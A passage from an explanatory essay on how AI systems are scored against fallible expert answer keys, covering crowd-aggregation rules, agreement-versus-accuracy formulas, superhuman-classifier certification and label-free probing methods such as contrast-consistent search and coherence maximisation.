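The method also worked fairly well with real people, in tests on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. These reductions are relative, so if the majority had been wrong on 30 questions out of 100, the method would have been wrong on about 24. In the art survey, professionals tended to guess too low when they didn't recognise a work.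 A few professionals who knew a piece was expensive and expected others to underestimate it could shift the result.

Prelec and his colleagues warn that real respondents do not match the ideal respondents assumed in their proofs. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out that if people have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the rule picks the majority answer.

The rule has a more serious problem when applied to expert consensus. Prelec says it works when the crowd has enough information to settle the question. In 1975 hardly any ulcer specialists suspected bacteria, so there was no informed minority for the rule to identify.

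The rule can also select the answer of a minority that is merely stubborn. In a hypothetical survey, 99% of virologists say that HIV causes AIDS, but the average prediction is 99.5% because most of them underestimate the number of deniers. Denial is then twice as popular as predicted (1% instead of 0.5%), so the rule selects it. The mathematical model excludes this case by assuming that everyone correctly understands how opinions depend on the truth. When nearly everyone agrees, a small error in estimating the minority's size is enough to reverse the answer.

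### Polling language models

Language models could easily provide a crowd, since a researcher can put the same question to one model many times or to several different models. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether any way of combining the answers would yield the correct one. They asked five freely available models from three families each question 25 times, for up to 125 votes per question. The four question sets covered common sense, general facts, expert-level problems, and events that happened after the models' training data ended.

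Researchers compared five rules for combining language models' answers, including majority vote, two rules that relied on the models' stated confidence, and the surprisingly popular rule, for which they asked each model what percentage of language models would say yes. No rule consistently beat a single answer from a single model. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as guessing. On factual questions, the surprisingly popular rule scored within about two percentage points of majority vote for each model.

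The most striking result was that reversing the surprisingly popular rule, so that it chose the answer less popular than predicted, gave the right answer to 80% of the expert-level questions. The researchers conclude that surprisingly popular answers tend to be right on some sets of questions and wrong on others, so nobody can rely on the rule without already knowing which kind of set they have.

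That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weaker support for it than it looks. It rests on only 35 questions. The paper's appendix describes them as a case where the rule brought large gains, which contradicts the main text, but the detailed scores agree with the main text. The questions also come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators kept questions that leading models had got wrong. On yes-or-no questions chosen that way, other models are likely to do worse than a coin toss, so reversing almost any rule based on their answers will seem to work.

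The evidence that models make the same mistakes is stronger. On a set of mathematics problems, when more than one model got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Changing the setting that makes a model's answers more random altered its most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. The researchers also showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, and some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would explain. This agreement shows shared habits, which needn't be shared false beliefs, but both make a second model's vote less informative than it appears.

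The surprisingly popular rule works only if a minority of respondents knows the answer and knows that others don't. Five models trained on much the same text may include no such minority, and 25 answers from one model are even less likely to contain one. The models in this study were much better at predicting how other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was correct. Their stated confidence in an answer was nearly as closely related to whether it matched the majority's as to whether it was correct.

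The largest of the five models had 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. More capable models may behave differently, but not necessarily better, since earlier work that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. The team suggests using predicted agreement to flag risky questions, which a system could then look up or pass to a person. That would draw attention to questions where a shared mistake is possible, but finding the mistake would take information from outside the crowd.

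## What does a score against a fallible answer key measure?

A score against expert consensus measures how often a system gives the experts' answer. The experts are usually right, so the score is usually close to the system's accuracy, but on yes-or-no questions the two can differ by as much as the key's error rate. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that always answers correctly scores 95%, and a system that copies the experts scores 100%.

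### Agreement and true accuracy

The agreement score is the share of questions on which a system gives the key's answer. True accuracy is the share on which its answer is correct. Researchers want to know true accuracy but can only observe the agreement score.

For yes-or-no questions, three numbers determine both:

- *k*, the share of questions on which the key is right
- *r*, the chance that the system is right where the key is right
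- *m*, the chance that the system repeats the key's error where the key is wrong

A system earns a mark when it and the key are both right, and also when they are both wrong. The agreement score *A* is therefore

*A* = *kr* + (1 − *k*)*m*

The system's answer is in fact correct when it and the key are both right, or when the key is wrong and the system gives the opposite answer. True accuracy *s* is therefore

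*s* = *kr* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*)

The table shows four systems taking a test with *k* = 0.95, which is within the range estimated earlier for a mixed set of health questions.

| System | *r* | *m* | Agreement score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Perfect imitator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Imitator that slips on 2% of questions | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93.2% |
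| Correct on 97% of questions, whether or not the key is | 97% | 3% | 92.3% | 97% |

The two imitators get the highest scores and have the lowest true accuracy. Subtracting one formula from the other shows why:

*A* − *s* = (1 − *k*)(2*m* − 1)

The score is too high if a system repeats more than half of the key's errors, and too low if it repeats fewer than half. The score differs from the system's true accuracy by at most 1 − *k*, which is 5 percentage points here.

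A score of 90% on this test therefore means a true accuracy between 85% and 95%, and a score of 95% means one between 90% and 100%. Once a score passes the key's own accuracy of 95%, each further mark lowers the highest true accuracy the system could have. Suppose the test has 500 questions, 25 of them with false answers in the key, and a system matches the key on 490. The key is right on only 475, so the system must have repeated at least 15 of the false answers, and its true accuracy is between 93% and 97%. At a score of 100%, its true accuracy is exactly 95%.

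In practice nobody knows *k* exactly, so nobody can see where that point is.

### If the system's errors are independent of the key's

Researchers who use fallible keys have a good reply to all this. Suppose the system is just as likely to be right where the key is wrong as where the key is right. Then *r* equals *s*, *m* equals 1 − *s*, and the agreement score becomes

*A* = *ks* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *s*)

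This rises with *s* whenever *k* is more than one half. With *k* = 0.95, each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.9 points to the score, so a better system still gets a better score and the ranking survives. Anyone who knows *k* can also work backwards from the score to the true accuracy:

*s* = (*A* − (1 − *k*)) / (2*k* − 1)

A score of 92.3% then means a true accuracy of 97%. (If *k* were below one half, as in a test made up mostly of the experts' mistakes, the ranking would be upside down.)

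Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, made this assumption and asked how many test items with unreliable labels are worth one with a perfect label. They found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. The usual formula for sampling error shows that the number is higher for very good systems than for mediocre ones. With a 95% accurate key, it is about 1.7 if the system is right 90% of the time, 3 if it is right 97% of the time, and 7 if it is right 99% of the time.

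Doctors have the same problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), which applies its method to COVID-19 antigen tests, cites a way to calculate the new test's true accuracy. The calculation works if the older test's error rates are known exactly and the two tests make their errors independently among people with the same true health status.

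Some systems even make fewer errors than the people who supply the answers. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that labels from email users or outside adjudicators contain more errors than the best spam filters make, including filters trained on labels from the same source. This is possible if the labeling errors are mostly scattered slips, such as clicking the wrong button. These slips form no pattern for the filter to learn, so it learns what spam looks like from the other labels.

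A system trained on a profession's textbooks also learns the false beliefs that the whole profession shares, such as the acid theory of ulcers.

### If the system shares the key's errors

A system and the answer key have correlated errors when they share more errors than chance would produce. An imitator is the extreme case because it repeats all of the key's errors. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would repeat only 5% of them if it made its own errors independently.

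*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the meaning of a score depends on whether the system's errors are independent of the key's. In its example, the key is right on 90 items out of 100. A system that answers all 100 correctly scores 90%. So does a system that repeats all 10 of the key's errors and makes 10 more of its own, though its true accuracy is 80%. Learning more about how the people who wrote the key make mistakes doesn't help tell these systems apart, because that depends on how each system's mistakes relate to theirs. Resnick and colleagues conclude that independence is generally not a safe assumption.

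The assumption that labelers make independent errors is nevertheless common. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, surveys statistical models of unreliable labels and finds that most of them make it. Valenstein warned in 1990 that a new diagnostic test looks more accurate than it is if its errors are highly correlated with those of the test it is compared against. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance* adds that such warnings don't define "highly correlated" precisely. For overall accuracy on yes-or-no questions, the formula for *A* − *s* provides a definition, since the score is too high when *m* is above one half.

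Rankings can be wrong even when no system copies anyone, because some questions are harder than others. Resnick and colleagues construct a case with two systems, three kinds of question, and a key set by the majority vote of three human raters. The table gives each system's true accuracy and, in the last row, its overall agreement score.

| Kind of question | Share of the test | Chance that one rater is right | System A | System B |
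|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Hard | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |
| All questions, true accuracy | | | 74% | 64% |
| All questions, agreement score | | | 63.1% | 63.3% |

System A is ten points more accurate than System B but scores slightly lower against the answer key. Most of its advantage is on the hard questions, where the raters' majority is right only 56% of the time, so it gets little credit for being right there. System B is better on the medium questions, where the majority is nearly always right. The example is artificial, but a system that knew more than the experts would probably have a similar problem, since its extra knowledge would matter most on questions where the experts are unreliable.

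Adding raters helps only with errors that they make independently. In another of the team's simulations, a system that is right 99% of the time scores 74% against a single error-prone rater and 88% against the majority of five. With enough raters, its score would reach 99%. But if 95% of a profession believes something false, a specialist picked at random gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, and the majority of five gives it 99.9% of the time.

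### Can the score be corrected?

Developers now often have one language model judge another's answers, and they have worked out how to correct for the judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts the score using the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones, a system that is right half the time gets a raw score of 60%. Researchers who know the judge's error rates can recover the true 50%. Otherwise, they can estimate the rates by having people mark a sample of the same answers.

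An answer key can be treated as a judge too, but its error rates depend on the system being scored. With a 95% accurate key, a system with independent errors has 95% of its correct answers accepted and 5% of its wrong ones. A system that imitates the key has all of its answers accepted, right or wrong. A correction calculated for one system would therefore be badly wrong for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not hold equally well for both.

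Collecting more scores of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies judges that compare pairs of texts and may favour some feature unrelated to quality. Nobody can tell from the comparisons alone how much of a judge's preference is due to quality and how much to bias, so any statistical method that separates the two relies on an assumption. Researchers can test that assumption with a few trusted labels. The equivalent for an answer key would be a few questions whose true answers someone has established independently, including some that the key gets wrong.

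Even without trusted answers, a large enough difference in scores shows which system is more accurate. Each system's score is within 1 − *k* of its true accuracy, so if two scores differ by more than 2(1 − *k*), the system with the higher score is more accurate, whatever errors it shares with the key. With a 95% accurate key, that means a lead of more than ten percentage points. Scores against such a key can therefore show that a system scoring 90% knows more than one scoring 60%, but not whether one scoring 98% knows more than one scoring 94%.

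Resnick and colleagues found no theoretically justified way to use human labels when three conditions all hold: the questions have objective answers, no independent record of those answers exists, and a mistake on a hard question matters as much as one on an easy question. They consider this combination uncommon in practice, but testing whether a system knows more than the experts meets all three, at least on questions that nobody has settled by other means.

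### Who is right when they disagree?

When a system contradicts the key, one of them must be wrong on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the system is right in this share of disagreements:

(1 − *k*)*s* / [(1 − *k*)*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)]

A 95% accurate key to 1,000 questions is wrong on 50 of them. A system with a true accuracy of 97% corrects about 48 of those errors and gets about 29 of the other 950 questions wrong, so it is right in 63% of its 77 disagreements with the key. A system with a true accuracy of 90% corrects 45 of the key's errors but gets 95 of the other questions wrong, so it is right in only 32% of its 140 disagreements. The two systems correct almost the same number of errors, but the weaker system's disagreements are less reliable because many more of them are its own mistakes.

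The key's accuracy matters just as much. The next table gives the share of disagreements in which the system is right, assuming the system and the key err independently.

| Key's accuracy | System 90% accurate | System 95% accurate | System 97% accurate | System 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| 80% | 69% | 83% | 89% | 96% |

A very good system that contradicts a basic fact of anatomy is probably wrong, but it may well be right when it contradicts a treatment recommendation that rests on expert opinion. To use the table this way, though, researchers need to know the system's accuracy on that kind of question. A system that is 97% accurate overall could be much less accurate on poorly tested treatments, as the experts are.

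One useful result doesn't need independence. Subtracting the key's accuracy from the system's gives

*s* − *k* = (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*) − *k*(1 − *r*)

The first term on the right is the share of questions on which the system corrects the key, and the second is the share on which it contradicts a correct key. So the system is more accurate than the key exactly when it is right in more than half of their disagreements. The imitator that slips on 2% of questions scores 98% but fails this test, because it is right in only 5% of its disagreements with the key. To apply the test, researchers must find out whether the system or the key was right in each disagreement, which can be hard, but they can ignore every question on which the two agree.

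### Twenty-five questions out of 500

On a 500-question test with a 95% accurate key, a perfect system and a perfect imitator give the same answer to 475 questions. Only the other 25 can tell them apart. Here is how three fairly similar systems would do:

| System | Correct where the key is right (of 475) | Key errors repeated (of 25) | Agreement score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 470 | 25 | 99% | 94% |
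| Y | 470 | 20 | 98% | 95% |
| Z | 465 | 25 | 98% | 93% |

System Y is the same as X except that it corrects five of the key's errors, which lowers its score by a point. System Z also scores a point below X, because it makes five ordinary mistakes. By score alone, X ranks first and Y and Z tie, although Y is the most accurate of the three and Z the least. A developer who kept the highest-scoring version would therefore discard Y, even though it correctly answers questions the experts got wrong.

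Even a full list of the 25 errors wouldn't allow a precise estimate of how often a system is right where the key is wrong. If it were right on 15 of them, its long-run success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. The errors also may not be independent. A key compiled in 1975 could have given false answers about the causes, relapse and treatment of ulcers because its compilers accepted the acid theory, and a system might have got all those questions right just by doubting that theory. Nobody has a list of the errors when the test is written, because a compiler who knew which entries were false would correct them.

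### Certifying a system as better than people

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, tried to show that a system beats human annotators without knowing any of the true answers. They looked for an upper bound on the annotators' true accuracy and a lower bound on the system's. If the system's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the system must be more accurate.

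The ceiling comes from how often the annotators agree with one another. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability *a*. If their being right is independent, they are both right *a*² of the time, and whenever they are both right they agree. They therefore agree at least *a*² of the time, which means that *a* can't be more than the square root of their rate of agreement. Two annotators who agree on 81% of questions are right at most 90% of the time. For a group of *K* annotators, the ceiling is

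*U* = √(average of P(*i* and *j* agree) over all *K*² pairs)

The pairs include each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement and raises the ceiling more than necessary. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter version that leaves out those pairs, but it is approximate and not guaranteed to be a ceiling. Both versions assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right.

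The floor is the system's ordinary score against the annotators' combined answer, such as their majority vote. This floor is valid if, on the questions where the combined answer is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. For yes-or-no questions, that means *m* is at most one half, and by the formula for *A* − *s*, the score then cannot exceed the true accuracy.

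Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers, and both held. They generated 100 images of coloured objects and 100 of various shapes, and ten online workers said which colour or shape was most common in each. On the shape task, for example, workers were right 54.2% of the time overall and 58.6% of the time when another worker was right. When the workers' combined answer was wrong, the stronger of two image-recognition models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. But these models learned from randomly generated images and presumably never saw the workers' answers, so they had little chance to learn human mistakes.

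The team then applied the method to published results on language tasks, where nobody has the true answers.

| Task | Test items | Annotators per item | Guaranteed ceiling for people | Tighter ceiling | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10,000 | 5 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| Is a text positive or negative? | 1,821 | 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
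| How positive is it, on a five-point scale? | 2,210 | 3 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |

The best systems passed on the first two tasks and failed on the five-point scale. After allowing for sampling error, Xu and colleagues had more than 99.9% confidence in the result for sentences but at most 62% in the result for positive and negative texts. These figures use the tighter, approximate ceiling and presume that the assumptions hold. Systems like these learn from labels that people supplied, so they may well have learned some of the annotators' mistakes. The team recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers wherever possible.

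The method fails for both an imitator and a real consensus, but for different reasons. An imitator repeats every error in the combined answer, so *m* is 1 and the floor is false. With a 95% accurate key, the method would put the imitator's true accuracy at 100% or more when it is 95%.

If every pair of experts agrees on every question, the result is still correct but uninformative. It puts the ceiling on the experts' accuracy at 100%, and no system can score above that. The ceiling holds even if the experts are all wrong, because it is only an upper limit on their accuracy. Lehner, of the research organisation MITRE, also uses agreement between experts to estimate their accuracy, in a method for testing systems that may be much more accurate than the experts. That method can't reveal a unanimous mistake either.

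The method becomes usable again when experts disagree slightly. Suppose that on every question each expert independently gives the majority answer 95% of the time, and the majority is right on 95% of questions. Any two experts then agree 90.5% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 95.1%. The imitator scores 100% and passes. Its true accuracy is 95%, compared with 90.5% for the average expert, but it does better only because it always gives the majority answer. A printed list of the majority's answers would also be "superhuman" in this sense, which means more reliable than one typical person.

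### When the experts themselves are unsure

So far *k* has been one number for the whole test, but most keys are more reliable on some questions than on others. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, sort questions by *p*, the share of experts who chose the majority answer. They assume that a new expert will choose that answer with probability *p*, so the new expert's expected score on the question is also *p*.

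How much experts agree has a large effect on what counts as a good score. If they split 60 to 40 on every question, another expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more on a 100-question test. If they split 90 to 10, the chance is 99%. If they split evenly, an expert and a coin toss would both average 50%, so the scores don't distinguish skill from guessing.

The team tested the coin model on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others took the test alongside several AI models. Where the five were unanimous, the other three matched the key on an average of 95% of findings. Where the five split three to two, the other three matched it on 63%, close to the 60% the model predicts.

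The gap between radiologists and AI models also depended on how much the experts agreed. When the question was whether the image showed a medical device, the radiologists scored 98% on the unanimous cases, while Google's Gemini 3.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both scored 72%. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists scored 67% and the models 62% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 5 and 7. The uncertain cases could even rank models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 scored higher than its successor on those cases but lower on the unanimous ones.

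Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 200,000 mammogram readings, where an AI system trailed doctors by 42 points when two doctors agreed and by 25 when they didn't. This is weaker evidence because the "human" answers came from the same doctors who supplied the key, so the human score was bound to be 100% wherever those doctors agreed.

They recommend collecting several expert opinions on each question and reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, especially when even experts score poorly. This is good advice for a consensus test because it would stop a system from appearing to match the experts merely because the experts couldn't agree. It would also show whether the system disagrees with the experts mostly on questions that they find doubtful themselves.

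But *p* measures how many experts give an answer, and *k* measures how often the answer is true. The coin model defines the correct answer as the majority's, and Elangovan and colleagues say that for objective questions the key's probability can be treated as 1. That assumption rules out the possibility that all the experts are wrong. In 1975, a question about the cause of ulcers would have gone into the group with the highest agreement, where the method treats the key as most reliable. A system that correctly blamed bacteria would have had that answer counted among its clearest mistakes.

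## Do label-free methods find the truth or what people believe?

Label-free methods don't use the experts' answers, but they draw on language models that learned from text the experts wrote. A method could therefore recover what experts believe and score well against an answer key based on their consensus. Researchers have tried three ways of picking out true answers without a key: looking inside the model for a pattern that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, choosing answers that fit together, and rewarding answers that help predict other answers. All three can pick out a false answer that all the experts believe.

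### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which uses a model's activations rather than its output. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a text.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
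3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This mostly removes the obvious difference between the two texts, which is their last word.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns a text's activations into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of *p*⁺ and the "No" text a probability of *p*⁻, training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

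(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% to everything, so the second term penalizes low confidence and is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. The formula doesn't use correct answers. It also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better accuracy. Choosing this way used the answer key once, though they describe a way to choose without labels.

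The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. After one model read a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe was finding something other than the answer the model was about to give.

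A label-free probe doesn't necessarily find the truth. Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1975 is asked, "Do bacteria cause most stomach ulcers?" The probe could detect any of several features, which are patterns in the model's activations that represent something.

| What the probe picks up | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What specialists believed in 1975 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
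| The model's own estimate, if it is 70% sure that bacteria are the cause | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| No opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The specialists' belief gets as low a loss as the truth. It gets a lower loss than the model's own estimate, because the loss penalises doubt and the specialists had none. If the model had worked out from scattered reports that bacteria were probably to blame, the textbook answer would still get a lower loss than the model's.

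### How many features behave like truth?

Burns and colleagues expected few features to satisfy these conditions. For example, "this text is about medicine" has the same value for both texts in a pair, so it fails the consistency term. Burns accepts that "what a human would say" might pass, but he expects so few such features that researchers could list them all and identify the right one with further tests. For instance, on a question too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should be near 0% or 100%.

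This would work on questions people know they can't answer. The ulcer specialists of 1975 thought they had the answer, so both features would have given high-confidence answers and the test would have provided no basis for choosing between them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that far more features qualify. They prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. It would be sorting questions by letter count, yet both terms of the loss would be zero for every question.

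The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would produce it or that a formula as simple as the one Burns and colleagues used could express it. The result of training depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. Their main results are for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first two experiments, the probe had to sort film reviews into positive and negative.

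In the first experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. Two standard statistical methods for finding the main pattern in a set of data gave similar results.

The second experiment is closer to expert consensus. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The researchers chose her verdict on each review at random and included it in the prompt. The probes predicted Alice's verdict and not what the review said. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matched the one in Alice's verdict, so the result doesn't establish that they found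 a feature for expert opinion.

The third experiment avoids that problem because Alice never states a view on the text in question. The task is to identify a text's topic, and the prompt includes examples of Alice doing this. She answers correctly unless the text is about a company, in which case she deliberately answers wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so chance determined whether a researcher got the correct answer or Alice's. The two statistical methods mostly gave the correct answer.

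Farquhar and colleagues also dispute the idea that there are few features to check. They argue that a model that predicts internet text would do better if it represented what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and which superstitions people hold. Each of these would behave like truth under negation, since people who believe a claim generally reject its opposite. The third experiment supports this, though it involved one invented character and nobody has counted such features in a real model. What specialists believe would be particularly useful to represent, because so much text is written by them or based on their work.

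The consistency condition may contribute little to accuracy. Burns and colleagues got 71.2% accuracy with their full method and 70.1% by taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most, which makes no use of the logic of negation. Both methods seem to find whatever differs most between the two texts, which is often the truth when there is no other strong difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately, but this made no appreciable difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems with a distracting opinion in the prompt.

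### Answers that fit together

Wen and colleagues ask more of the answers than that each be the opposite of its negation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, takes a set of unlabelled claims and looks for the true-or-false labels that best support one another. It gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = *α* × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To calculate mutual predictability, the method hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the results. Labelling two different answers to the same maths problem "true" would be a contradiction, for example. The number *α* sets how much weight mutual predictability gets relative to contradictions.

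The penalty for contradictions is there mainly to rule out labeling every claim "true", which would make each label very easy to predict from the rest.

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try, so the method searches:

1. Label a few claims at random (eight usually works well).
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
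3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score has gone up. If it has gone down, keep the change only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, returning to earlier labels from time to time so that mistakes can be corrected.

The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. This gave 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for training on the benchmark's own labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search.

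Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features are consistent under negation. It does raise the bar, because the labels must now follow a pattern that the model can recognise from examples. But an established false theory is exactly such a pattern. Consider four claims about ulcers:

| Claim | Acid theory | Bacterial theory |
|---|---|---|
| Excess acid is the main cause of ulcers. | True | False |
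| Bacteria are the main cause of ulcers. | False | True |
| Healed ulcers return because some patients have a lasting tendency to them. | True | False |
| Antibiotics can stop ulcers from returning. | False | True |

Both columns are internally consistent. Suppose a model trained on the medical literature of 1975 assigned each hidden label a probability of 90% in the first column and 70% in the second. Mutual predictability would then be 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42 for the acid theory and 4 × ln 0.7 = −1.43 for the bacterial theory, so the method would choose acid. It would choose bacteria only if the model had connected the evidence for them so well that those labels became easier to predict. A very capable model might do that, but the score rewards a theory for being coherent in the model's predictions, and textbooks are written to be coherent.

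There is some evidence that the method can be more accurate than human judgement. In the test with pairs of blog posts, scored against the bloggers' own reports, it got 80% right, about the same as training on the correct answers. Reproducing people's guesses would have scored about 60%. This is the strongest evidence that any of these methods can beat human opinion. But no profession had studied those posts and settled on wrong answers, so there was no mistaken expert consensus for the method to find instead of the truth.

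Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a task they expected it to fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, defined that poem as the better one, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model's notion of a good poem doesn't depend on the sun, and nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. The method can draw out a concept only if it is salient, meaning that it already stands out to the model. Whether the method finds truth or consensus on a medical question may therefore depend on which is more salient.

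A check by Wen and colleagues suggests that the method's mistakes aren't random. They took a set of correct labels and spoiled some at random until the set was only as accurate as the method's labels. The model learned less from the spoiled set. They suspect that the method's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the method's errors reflect that understanding, which the model got from human text.

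### When something stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues directly tested what happens when a method could pick up on something other than the truth. They tried contrast-consistent search, several other probes, and a method related to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tried methods that learn from correct answers to easier questions. They ran these tests on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

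The first task Canavan and colleagues set was to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. When the prompt added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in a different tense changed them by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it stood out most.

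They then used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for whether it was correct and another for whether it leaned left or right, and the two labels were unrelated. Every method found political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but nearly every method still followed leaning more closely than correctness when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions combined many probes, each based on a different direction in which the activations varied. With online comments, most methods tracked whether a comment was toxic at least as closely as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

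Another experiment, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, mixed maths solutions with political opinions on questions such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions, which have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths. This share would be 50% if a method scored both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it kept the opinions near the middle. It was below 60% for every label-free method, even though some ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

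This weakens Burns's proposal, which relied on confidence to distinguish a model's own belief from human opinion. If a method is as confident about gun rights as about arithmetic, its confidence on a question that no human can answer shows little about whether the model knows the answer.

None of these experiments used expert consensus as the competing feature. The professor comes closest, but he is one person in the prompt, and his answers were random. When they misled a method, its accuracy dropped and the researchers noticed. A medical consensus comes from thousands of documents in the training data and is usually right, so if a method found consensus instead of truth, the failure would be harder to detect and therefore more dangerous. The method would still answer most questions correctly, and where the consensus is wrong, a consensus key would give it full marks, as it would the imitator.

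### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, take an idea from economics called peer prediction. They ask several language models the same question and reward each one according to how much its answer helps a separate, often much weaker, model to predict what the others said. They call the weaker model the "expert", but "predictor" is clearer here. If the predictor gave another participant's answer a probability of *P* beforehand and *P*′ after seeing yours, your score is

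ln *P*′ − ln *P*

Raising the probability from 50% to 80% earns 0.47 points, and lowering it from 50% to 20% loses 0.92. The idea is that an honest, informative answer is linked to the other answers because they all depend on the world, and a lie breaks that link.

The method has a mathematical guarantee when all the participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. In that case, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. According to a second theorem, this still roughly holds when starting beliefs differ, as long as the group is large and its members come from the same varied population.

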